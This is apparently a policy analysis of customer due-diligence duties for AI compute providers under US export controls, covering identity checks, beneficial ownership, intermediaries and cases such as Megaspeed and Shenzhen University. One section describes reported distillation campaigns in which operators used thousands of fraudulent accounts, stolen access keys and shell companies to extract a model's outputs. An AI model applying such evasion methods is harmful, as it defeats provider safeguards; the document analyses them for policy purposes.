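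The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes other lenders inspecting borrowers' lists of end customers. It also reports that a private credit fund stepped back from a $300 million loan for chips in a Thai data center expected to serve Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

The lenders are asking about licences because the US government began to require them, and a refused licence could leave a borrower unable to repay. Their questions therefore don't prove that the market does the checking by itself. The practice is also patchy. Around a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in November that their firms had not changed their loan terms. Lenders also have less influence over the largest general cloud companies, which pay for data centers out of operating cash, according to Global Data Center Hub.

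### Four ways to buy the same computing power

The developer could get its 4,000 chips in several ways, and each leaves a different company with a different part of the picture.

| Arrangement | What the seller knows | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with a general cloud company | The contracting company, its payments, its chips and its machine use | Related accounts under other names; computing power from other providers; the customer's own users |
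| Direct contract with a specialist AI cloud | The same, often with more technical detail from joint engineering work | Computing power from other providers; end users, especially if the customer is itself a cloud company |
| Sale through an intermediary | The provider knows the intermediary and the machine use; the intermediary knows its customer | The provider may never learn who the customer is; the intermediary may not see the machine records |
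| Space leased to a customer that owns its chips | The tenant, its rent, and its needs for power, cooling and network connections | Chip hours, user accounts, the tenant's customers and possibly the exact chips |

A general cloud company has the widest range of records but also the most customers to tell apart. If the developer's affiliates opened ten accounts in different countries with 400 chips each, they might look like ten medium-sized customers. Splitting the chips would hinder training, because it is much harder to train one large model on ten separate groups of chips than on a single cluster. It would be less of a problem if the developer only wanted to serve a finished model.

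A specialist AI cloud has fewer customers, and its engineers get to know them well. But some of these customers are cloud companies themselves. CoreWeave says that several of the large general cloud companies it competes with are also its customers. If one of them rents the chips out again, as Microsoft does, the specialist may know nothing about the business using them.

Intermediaries separate the customer's name from the record of what the customer does. To address this, the 2024 proposed cloud rule would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and data center companies, objected that the proposal ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. The objection has merit, because a provider can require a reseller to collect names but has to trust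 it to do so properly. The reseller may also not want to give its customer list to a supplier that could approach those customers directly.

A data center's owner learns the least when the customer owns the chips and only rents space. CoreWeave itself rents this way at many sites, leasing a fixed capacity in other companies' data centers on multi-year terms. Its landlords have to provide a great deal of electricity, fast connections and often liquid cooling, so they can tell that it runs AI machines and roughly estimate how many. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight B200 chips draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, so the developer's 500 servers would need a little over 7 megawatts before cooling. The landlord could tell from the electricity meter that the machines were busy, but not whose work they were doing.

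The landlord also has less control than a company that rents out chips. It can stop all of the tenant's customers at once by cutting the power, but it cannot stop just one. Yet under the remote access rule, it may be responsible for a licence when the end user changes.

Bridge and its lenders know that Zenlayer has replaced Megaspeed as Bridge's tenant. But Zenlayer is a cloud provider, so they would have to ask for more than the tenant's name to find out who uses the computing power now.

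### Would enhanced checks be redundant?

If a provider already knows its biggest customers well, a legal duty to investigate them might produce only paperwork. The Commerce Department made part of this argument itself. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Commerce believed that many US providers and foreign resellers already collected the data that its 2024 proposal would require. Commerce meant this as reassurance about the burden, and said the rule would bring everyone up to a common baseline. Gilbert + Tobin suspected that this was a "pious hope", but the rule would have made little difference to any company that already collected the data.

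Redundant checks would matter less if they were quick and cheap. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days. Commerce estimated $39 and 20 minutes for a cloud customer. Bank reviews cover more than the basic identification in the 2024 proposal, so they are a better guide to the time and expense of enhanced due diligence. Even $4,500 is about 0.001% of a $420 million contract, but a seven-month delay would be more serious for a developer racing its competitors.

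The checks would be redundant only if providers already investigate large customers for commercial reasons, their investigations cover the same facts, and it is enough for the provider to know those facts.

There is plenty of evidence for the commercial motive. A provider that borrows money to buy chips for a customer has to care whether the customer will still exist in five years. But this motive depends on the provider's financial risk, which can differ greatly from the risk to the public. A customer that pays in advance poses little credit risk. A well-funded front company might therefore face less scrutiny than an honest start-up with little money.

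Many of the customers that regulators care about are commercially unimportant, with accounts too small to concern most chief executives. The export limit equals about 758 H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those chips would bring in about $5 million a quarter, or 0.14% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Export controls give providers a reason to look beyond whether a customer can pay. A specialist cloud that lost its access to Nvidia chips might not survive, so it has a strong incentive to examine even a small customer that pays promptly. A defender of the redundancy argument could fairly cite this incentive, but it depends on the threat of legal penalties, which is absent for a training run that breaks no export rule. It supports the view that providers need little detailed instruction once they are liable, but gives no reason to think they would check as carefully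 without liability.

The claim that commercial investigations cover the same facts is strongest for basic identity. The records of a $420 million contract would already contain nearly everything on the 2024 proposal's list.

But a credit analyst and an export control officer look for different things in a customer's ownership. Suppose the customer is a Singapore subsidiary whose rich Chinese parent company guarantees its payments. The parent makes the customer safer in the analyst's view, but it may also mean that the data center needs an export licence. An ordinary name search will not flag the parent if it is not on any restricted list. The analyst may also have no interest in a 30% shareholder that has promised no money.

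Providers know even less about their customers' AI models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models when deciding whether to report a training run. The request is reasonable, since providers cannot inspect the models, and it implies that they would often be repeating what the customer told them.

These gaps arguably matter little for the largest customers. Everyone in the industry knows who runs OpenAI and Anthropic and that both companies train frontier models, so collecting their directors' home addresses would be a waste of effort. The redundancy argument is most convincing for such companies. It does not apply to an unfamiliar company that orders 4,000 chips through a new subsidiary, and a provider cannot know which kind of customer it has until it has asked a few questions. Providers could sensibly omit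 the questions whose answers are already well established and keep the others.

The remaining claim is that only the provider needs to know what the contract reveals. The provider controls the machines, so it can act faster than any government, and officials can demand its records if they become suspicious. This may well be enough when a customer is on a sanctions list, since the provider knows about the listing and can refuse service.

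A large cloud provider's knowledge of a customer can be scattered across departments, though. The sales team may know the purpose, finance may know where the money comes from, and the engineers may know how the chips are used, while the person who decides whether a licence is necessary has seen none of this. The problem is worse when a customer uses several providers. If a developer rents 4,000 chips from each of three providers, each one sees a third of the developer's computing power and cannot work out the total.

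Heim and Egan proposed two remedies. They had already suggested that providers share customer information with each other, and this could be done with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Providers would also tell the Commerce Department, perhaps every six months, how much computing power customers in each region had contracted. Heim and Egan thought this would take little extra work because providers probably track these amounts already. The benefit would come entirely from combining the providers' figures, since no single company can see them all.

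Governments already have the power to ask for such information, and they often fail to use what they receive. But officials can only demand records if they know which company to approach, and it was journalists who uncovered the Shenzhen University case. A report that arrives without a request can show officials where to begin, if they read it.

The redundancy argument is therefore strongest for the identity of a few famous customers that buy directly. It is much weaker for ownership, end users behind an intermediary, and projects that span several providers.

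### Three ways a duty can add information

Each duty needs to be compared with what a particular provider would have on file without it. This comparison leaves out some other possible benefits, such as deterring a customer that would rather not answer questions, but it shows whether anyone ends up better informed, which can happen in three ways.

A due diligence duty can require a provider to collect new facts, meaning facts it did not have and had no commercial reason to get, such as the name of a person who owns 30% of the customer through an investment fund. Which facts are new depends on the arrangement. A cloud company already knows how many chips it rents out, but a landlord that has only measured electricity use may not know how many chips the customer has.

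A due diligence duty can make information the provider already has more reliable. The provider might replace the customer's own statement with independent evidence, such as a company registry entry, or find that last year's statement is no longer true. Recording the same answer from the customer again does not make it more reliable, though a signed declaration may help a little if the customer would face a penalty for lying.

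A duty can also pass a known fact to someone who can act on it. This helps only if the recipient didn't already know the fact, has the authority to act, and gets it in time. Sometimes an engineer only needs to tell the company's own compliance staff. Other facts have to reach a regulator. If three providers each report that the same customer has 4,000 chips, an official can see that it controls 12,000 and ask what they are for.

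## Verified identity

A provider records who the customer says it is, then verifies this against a source the customer does not control, such as a government register. If the customer is a company, the provider also has to confirm that the person placing the order is authorized to do so.

US banking rules require banks to collect identity information and then verify the customer's identity. Under a 2003 rule described in the Federal Register, a bank must collect at least each customer's name, address and identification number and, for individuals, date of birth. It must then verify the customer's identity, "to the extent reasonable and practicable", until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. The rule sets the minimum data but lets the bank decide much of how to check it, based on its judgement of risk. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 followed the same pattern.

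Verification can rely on documents, such as a passport or certificate of incorporation, or on other evidence, such as the bank's search of a register. A firm's written program should cover both methods and explain when to use each, as LexBlog says of a similar rule proposed for investment advisers. Cloud customers usually send their documents as computer files, which are easy to forge, so a provider has good reason to look for other evidence.

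Since a large cloud contract already records the customer's name and address, the value of an identity duty has to come from the checking.

### Checking a company and the people who act for it

Suppose a company new to the provider orders 4,000 B200 chips. The provider first looks it up in the official company register of the country where it says it is incorporated. The entry normally shows whether the company is still active, when it was formed, its registered address and often its directors. But in many countries anyone can form a company within days for a small fee, and registrars do not check everything that companies file. An entry is therefore good evidence that the company legally exists, but it does little to show that the company has a real business.

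The staff can also ask for a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. Many financial firms need one to trade, and anyone can look up the details behind a code for free. The code helps distinguish companies with similar names. If providers compared their customer lists, as Heim and Egan suggested, it would also help them match customers who might appear under slightly different names at each provider. Many private companies have no code, though. The organisations that issue the codes also rely largely on the same national registers, so the code adds little independent evidence.

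Next, the provider checks the signatory, the person who signs for the company. Company registration numbers are usually public, so an impostor can quote a real one. The provider might accept a director named in the register, or ask for a board resolution or power of attorney that names the signatory. It can then check the signatory's passport and call the company on a number it found independently. The 2024 proposed cloud rule would have required part of this only in some cases. According to the National Law Review, a provider would have had to obtain further information, including about signatories, if it doubted or could not verify a foreign customer's identity.

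The signatory may never use the machines. The customer's administrators create user accounts, issue access keys, and start and stop the work. They may be employees or outside contractors, and they can change many times during a five-year contract. The minimum list in the 2024 proposal did not include their names.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how the company verifies the identity of some of the people and organisations that use its AI models. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. The person acting for it shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts only the original physical document, not a scan or photocopy.

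The selfie connects the person to the passport, and the registration number connects the organisation to a register. The published requirements include nothing that connects the person to the organisation, such as a letter from a director. An impostor with a genuine passport and someone else's registration number might therefore pass, unless Anthropic also makes unpublished checks.

Leaving the signatory's authority unchecked may be an acceptable risk for an ordinary software subscription. The provider in a $420 million cloud contract has a strong commercial reason to check it, because a contract signed without authority may not bind the customer. Its lawyers will probably do so whether or not a regulator tells them to. They have less reason to check the customer's administrators, since the customer owes the money whoever runs the machines.

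### What an identity check would have found in the Shenzhen case

People often cite the Shenzhen University case to argue for customer checks. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a Reuters story from August 2024, describes the case. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technologies or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services as a provider, and all four used Chinese intermediaries.

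Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology, for a project that the tender document did not specify. Neither the university nor Yunda responded to Reuters.

If Yunda was Amazon's customer, Amazon could have fully verified Yunda's identity without learning about the university. It could have checked the register to confirm that Yunda existed and a passport to confirm who signed for it. The tender documents do not show whether Amazon knew about the university, but a duty to identify only the contracting party would not have required Amazon to find out.

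The university's name would not have given Amazon a legal reason to refuse either, because renting out the chips remotely did not violate US rules at the time. Amazon told Reuters that it complied with all applicable laws. Identity checks with a duty to report could have alerted the US government to the arrangement, but they could not have made it illegal.

The purchase was also small. At an assumed $3 per chip hour, $27,996 would rent one server with eight H100 chips for about seven weeks. Those eight chips provide roughly 127,000 TPP, or about 1% of the limit in the 2026 remote access rule. A duty that covered only high-compute customers would probably have missed this case, which is the one most often cited in support of such a duty, unless the provider had to add up everything Yunda bought for its various clients.

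Reuters found another tender closer to the scale at issue. In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. By Nvidia's specifications, those 4,000 chips would provide about 20 million TPP, well above the 2026 limit. A company called Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management won the contract in April. Reuters could not determine which cloud company, if any, was behind the contract, so the servers may have belonged to a Chinese operator that bought its chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022.

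The US government put the university on the Entity List in May 2024, after the award. A provider checking the list would have found the university in June but not in April, and only if it searched for the university's name and not just for the company in Hefei.

Intermediaries are also common in sales of the chips themselves. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). It found that universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals, and the chips were often a small part of a large mixed order. C4ADS recommends stronger verification requirements for intermediaries and more consistent enforcement.

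Enhanced due diligence would require an intermediary that buys cloud services for others to verify its own customers and give the results to the provider. The provider would then learn who those customers are, whereas checking the intermediary's papers more carefully would only make it more certain of the intermediary's identity. The provider would still depend on the intermediary's honesty, which it could test by asking for evidence on a sample of customers.

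### Thousands of small accounts

AI developers have a different identity problem. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 each, which the companies allegedly used for distillation (training one model on another's answers). One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

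Later figures were larger. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic, in a June letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

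All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using evidence such as internet addresses and request data. For identity checks, how the operators obtained so many accounts matters more than which company was responsible.

According to Anthropic, the operators used false identities, disposable email addresses, and fake or stolen credit cards. Requiring a passport and a live selfie would make creating accounts more expensive, since the operators would need a willing person or a convincing forgery for each one. Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that operators had exploited most. It can also require identification when it detects signs of resale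 or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

These measures had not ended the problem by September. Anthropic has not published a comparison of fraud with and without the checks, so their effect is hard to judge. But two of the methods it describes would defeat an ordinary identity check. Some operators used stolen access keys that belonged to legitimate companies, so verifying the account holder would not have identified them. MiniMax, one of the accused companies, allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent, and a shell company can have a valid register entry.

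High-compute customers cannot as easily spread their work across thousands of accounts. An operator can gather text from 24,000 accounts and combine it afterwards, but a large training run needs many chips on one fast network. A customer hiding its size would more likely use a few accounts with several hundred chips each. Verified identities could help the provider notice that the same person administers them all. Anthropic similarly connected some of the fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

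### Privacy, cost and the size of the group

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the 2024 proposal would affect far more people than the foreign customers it was aimed at, because anyone online might be foreign and cautious companies would therefore verify everyone. The coalition also thought the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blog hosting, and warned that people would in effect need "a license to use the Internet". It expected some customers to leave US providers as a result.

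The coalition also doubted that the checks would work. It cited a September 2023 report to the president by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors and might cause friction with US allies. The report is serious evidence against using identity checks to stop hackers, but it is less relevant to large AI customers, which the committee was not assessing. The committee also had in mind the collection of national identification information, which Commerce later left out of its proposal.

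For individuals, the privacy objection concerns both anonymity and the handling of their documents. A dissident who runs a website may have good reason not to give a company a passport, and stored passport images are an attractive target for thieves. When Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried about how the company would store and use their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says it does not use the images to train models and that its contractor, Persona, holds them.

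Identity checks can also exclude customers. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. A compute provider could wrongly judge a customer by its administrators' nationality. The headquarters test in the 2026 remote access rule applies to companies, so employing an engineer with a Chinese passport does not make a French company Chinese under the rule.

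Supporters of customer checks reply that providers would not have to look at what customers store or compute. The comment in Issues in Science and Technology compares the proposed checks to those of banks, which collect customer information and report suspicious activity without, it argues, subjecting customers to surveillance. The reply addresses the fear that officials would read private data, but not the objection to handing over identity documents. The comparison with banks will also not reassure anyone who already thinks banks report too much.

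The objections are weaker against a duty limited to high-compute customers. The provider can see the size of an order before it knows the customer's nationality, so it can identify these customers without checking everyone. A provider with 50 such customers that verified ten people at each would check 500 people, nearly all acting in a professional role. Even at $4,500 per customer, the top of the range the coalition cited for bank reviews, the total cost would be $225,000.

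The provider could reduce the intrusion further by recording a signatory's business address instead of the home address that Egan and Heim wanted, and by keeping the result of a passport check instead of a copy of the passport. But the narrower duty would do almost nothing about hackers who rent a few servers. A provider that wanted to catch customers splitting their orders would also need some information about customers below the threshold.

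### A famous customer and a new one

If OpenAI orders another 4,000 chips from a provider it has used for years, the useful check is whether the order and the new administrator accounts really come from OpenAI. A criminal who took over an administrator's account at a company that size could use a great deal of computing power before anyone questioned it. Providers and customers already have commercial reasons to prevent this, so a legal duty would mostly set a minimum standard for careless ones.

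A newly formed company has no history to rely on. The register might show that it was formed six weeks before it ordered the chips, which is useful to know but does not prove anything improper, since honest start-ups and new subsidiaries also begin this way. Verifying the director and administrators gives the provider real people to contact and names to compare with its other accounts. The duty adds the most when the customer pays in advance, because the finance department may not have looked for any of this.

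The company's director may work for a firm that forms companies for clients and supplies their directors. The provider can then verify both the company and the director correctly and still not know who wants to use the chips.

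## Beneficial ownership and the end user behind the customer

To find out who is behind such a company, a provider has to ask who owns it, who controls it and who will use the chips. These may be different people or organisations, and existing rules and proposals differ on which of them a provider must identify.

### Owners, parents, controllers and users

People often confuse the beneficial owner, who is always a natural person, with the ultimate parent, which is a company, and with the end user, which may have no stake in the customer. A party that owns less than half of the customer, or none of it, may still control it through board seats, special voting rights or a large loan.

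A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it, as OpenAI shows. After it reorganised in October 2025, OpenAI said that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and its own non-profit foundation about 26%. The foundation controls the company because it appoints the board. Neither shareholder is a natural person. Under FATF's standards, a bank that cannot find an individual who owns or controls a company records a senior manager instead. For OpenAI, that would probably be the chief executive, whose name compute providers already know.

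### One company, three tests

Suppose a Singapore company orders 4,000 B200 chips. Its founder, a Singaporean, owns 49%, and a London holding company owns the other 51%. A Shanghai company owns 51% of the London company. A businessman owns 40% of the Shanghai company, and thousands of small investors own the rest.

The founder meets the 25% ownership test that Egan and Heim's scheme shares with the 2024 proposed cloud rule. The businessman's indirect share is the product of the stakes along the chain:

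0.40 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.104, or 10.4%

On ownership alone, the provider would record only the founder. Both schemes also count anyone with substantial control, which might include the businessman, since a 40% stake is often enough to dominate a company whose other shares are spread among many holders. But the provider would have to judge who has control, rather than read a percentage from a document.

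The headquarters test in the 2026 remote access rule gives a different result. If "parent" means a company that owns more than half of another, the ownership chain runs from Singapore through London to Shanghai, and the data center's chip supplier may need a licence.

A third measure, the affiliates rule that BIS published in September 2025, uses a 50% test. It would extend the restrictions on Entity List organisations to foreign companies in which they own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, adding together the stakes of several listed owners. It follows the method the US Treasury uses for sanctions. If a listed organisation owns at least half of a company, everything that company owns counts as the listed organisation's. The rule would therefore cover the Singapore customer if the Shanghai company were on the Entity List, even though the Shanghai company's economic share of it is only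 26% (0.51 × 0.51).

Now suppose the founder buys 2% of the Singapore company from the London one, which leaves London with 49%.

| Situation | Individual found by the 25% ownership test | 50% test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| London owns 51%; Shanghai company not on the Entity List | Founder | Not restricted | Chinese parent |
| London owns 51%; Shanghai company on the Entity List | Founder | Restricted | Chinese parent |
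| London owns 49%; Shanghai company on the Entity List | Founder | Not restricted | Probably no Chinese parent |

That small sale changes the result of two tests, even if the Shanghai company keeps the same influence through board seats and loans. BIS therefore has good reason to ask companies to look for control as well as ownership, but this request gives providers no clear point at which to stop looking.

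The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, a company does not become subject to the Entity List just because a listed organisation owns it.

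### How Megaspeed became a customer

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a specialist AI cloud, in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia sold chips rather than renting out compute, but its review of Megaspeed is still a rare public example of how a large, well-funded company checked a buyer of this size.

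Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, answered questions from two House committees on 2 December 2026 about the customer review of Megaspeed. A committee aide said that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter agreed that the review "did not find any red flags" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review*, 2026).

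Neither fact proves wrongdoing, since new companies usually have no revenue and many change hands for ordinary reasons. But a company with no income needs another source of money to buy very expensive hardware, so Nvidia had good reason to ask who was paying and who now owned the shares. Nvidia may have known both facts and considered them harmless, or it may not have looked.

Megaspeed operated partly through Speedmatrix, its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If so, Alibaba was the end user but would not have appeared among Speedmatrix's shareholders.

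Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. They contain 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), but this total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. One entry is a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity at a YTL data center. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer.

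Two of the entries are for refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell modules from a supplier for $804 million, plus $136 million of components, or about $3.78 million per module. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits would have covered about 90% of the hardware's cost, making Apex close to being the project's financier as well as its tenant.

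Other entries also suggest that Megaspeed was buying machines with Apex in mind. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, and a separate $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The numbers could match by coincidence, but that would be surprising. Another order was for 818 H200 servers. If each server had eight chips, the two orders would have given Speedmatrix about 24,500 H200s. That is roughly 388 million TPP, or 32 times the limit in the 2026 remote access rule.

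Corporate filings also show that on 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex as security for its obligations. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that the pledge was still active in November 2026. A creditor with a claim on a company's machines can have a great deal of influence over the company without owning any shares. Nvidia could not have found the pledge when it approved Megaspeed in 2023, but anyone who searched the Malaysian records a year later might have.

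### What remains disputed about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Also in June, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

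Teter told the committees that he ordered the "no sell" listing after Megaspeed refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites. He said Nvidia did not tell the US government about the listing. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of chips after Nvidia's decision, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 23 November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open the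 next day.

The companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and plans to contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). In mid-November, Malaysia was still trying to establish whether any chips had left the country again (Malaysiakini, *Miti*, 2026). Reuters could not determine which of the recorded deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

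Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Huang. That alone does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed. Some US officials have accused Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

It is unclear even who controls Megaspeed. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Huang its controlling shareholder, while AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls it a company she "once controlled". Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Huang was less important there than she claimed. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) found corporate records that connect the company to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of other companies.

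These disputes matter legally because, before November 2026, US rules did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. If Megaspeed was an independent Singapore company and Alibaba only its tenant, the arrangement may have been lawful. If a Chinese company was Megaspeed's ultimate parent, or the chips were really going to Apex, exporters may have needed a licence from November 2023. Smuggling chips into China would be a more serious violation than either. An ownership check addresses only who Megaspeed's parent was.

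### American companies with Chinese owners

A company can also look American when its parent is Chinese. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) described two Nvidia customers as US-based companies with Chinese owners, though some commentary called them US-owned.

C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request. One of the two companies, RiCloud AI of San Jose, is a unit of Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*. As a "preferred partner" of Nvidia, RiCloud can buy advanced chips and get technical support. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

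The other company is Aivres, which sold Speedmatrix its Blackwell and H200 systems. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, but is not on the list itself. It used to share its parent's name and changed it after the US government blacklisted Chinese companies in the group in March 2023. Since 2024 it has exported about $3 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Southeast Asia.

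The affiliates rule might not change this even if it were in force. It concerns exports to foreign companies, and a sale from Nvidia to Aivres within California is not an export. When Aivres ships the servers abroad, whether it needs a licence depends mainly on who receives them. Nvidia would learn from an ownership check that Aivres has a blacklisted parent, but would still have to decide for itself whether to sell.

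Kenyon argues in *For Compliance Teams* (2026) that many analysts only search lists of restricted companies and are reassured by a US address. The two California companies support this criticism, since neither is on the Entity List and both have US addresses.

RiCloud recently signed a $120 million deal to lease servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company that earned $609,000 in profit last year. At that rate, the lease would cost nearly 200 years of profits. The whiskey company may have investors or plans to enter a new business, but RiCloud would need to know who is going to use the servers and who is paying for them, which ownership does not show.

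On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that another partner, a Southeast Asian company, is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. None of the tests handles partial state ownership easily. A 20% state holding would fall below both percentage thresholds and would not make the Chinese government the parent, although it might come with a board seat.

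### Do companies ask, and are the registers right?

The best-known evidence on whether businesses ask these questions comes from firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should establish who the real owner is. For a field experiment described in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries.

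The researchers randomly varied the emails. In some, the supposed client came from a low-risk country, while others showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and which identity documents it asked for. They did not form the companies.

In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any documents. Firms in reputed tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did little to improve compliance.

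These emails are more than a decade old, and a firm that earns a small fee for each company has less reason to be careful than a provider with a $420 million contract. Some firms might also have asked for documents later. Even so, the results show that having a rule is weak evidence that anyone is checking, especially if nobody tests it. When Commerce proposed its cloud rule in 2024, it asked the public whether providers should have to audit their identification programs, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Test orders from fictitious customers would be a good way to audit them.

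A provider that asks who owns a customer still needs something to check the answer against. Britain opened a public register of companies' owners in 2016, which let outsiders look for errors. The campaign group Global Witness analysed it in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. More than 335,000 companies said they had no beneficial owner. That can be true, because five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, but a dishonest company could also easily say it.

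In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani and colleagues examined Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own property. They found that information on the beneficial owners was missing or not publicly accessible for about 70% of the properties. They attributed most of these gaps to the design of the law, which kept details of trusts private, for example, rather than to companies breaking it.

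Britain has since given its registrar more power to challenge filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity. This should remove the infants from the register, but it will do less about a real adult who agrees to stand in for someone else.

Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies were supposed to start reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury in 2024. The Treasury expected the requirement to cover more than 32 million companies, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they do not have to name American owners.

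Compute providers lose fairly little from the change, because the Treasury's database was never public and access was mainly for law enforcement and banks. The law also exempted companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in US sales, which might have included Aivres. The change mainly makes it harder for investigators to follow up on a provider's suspicions about a small shell company.

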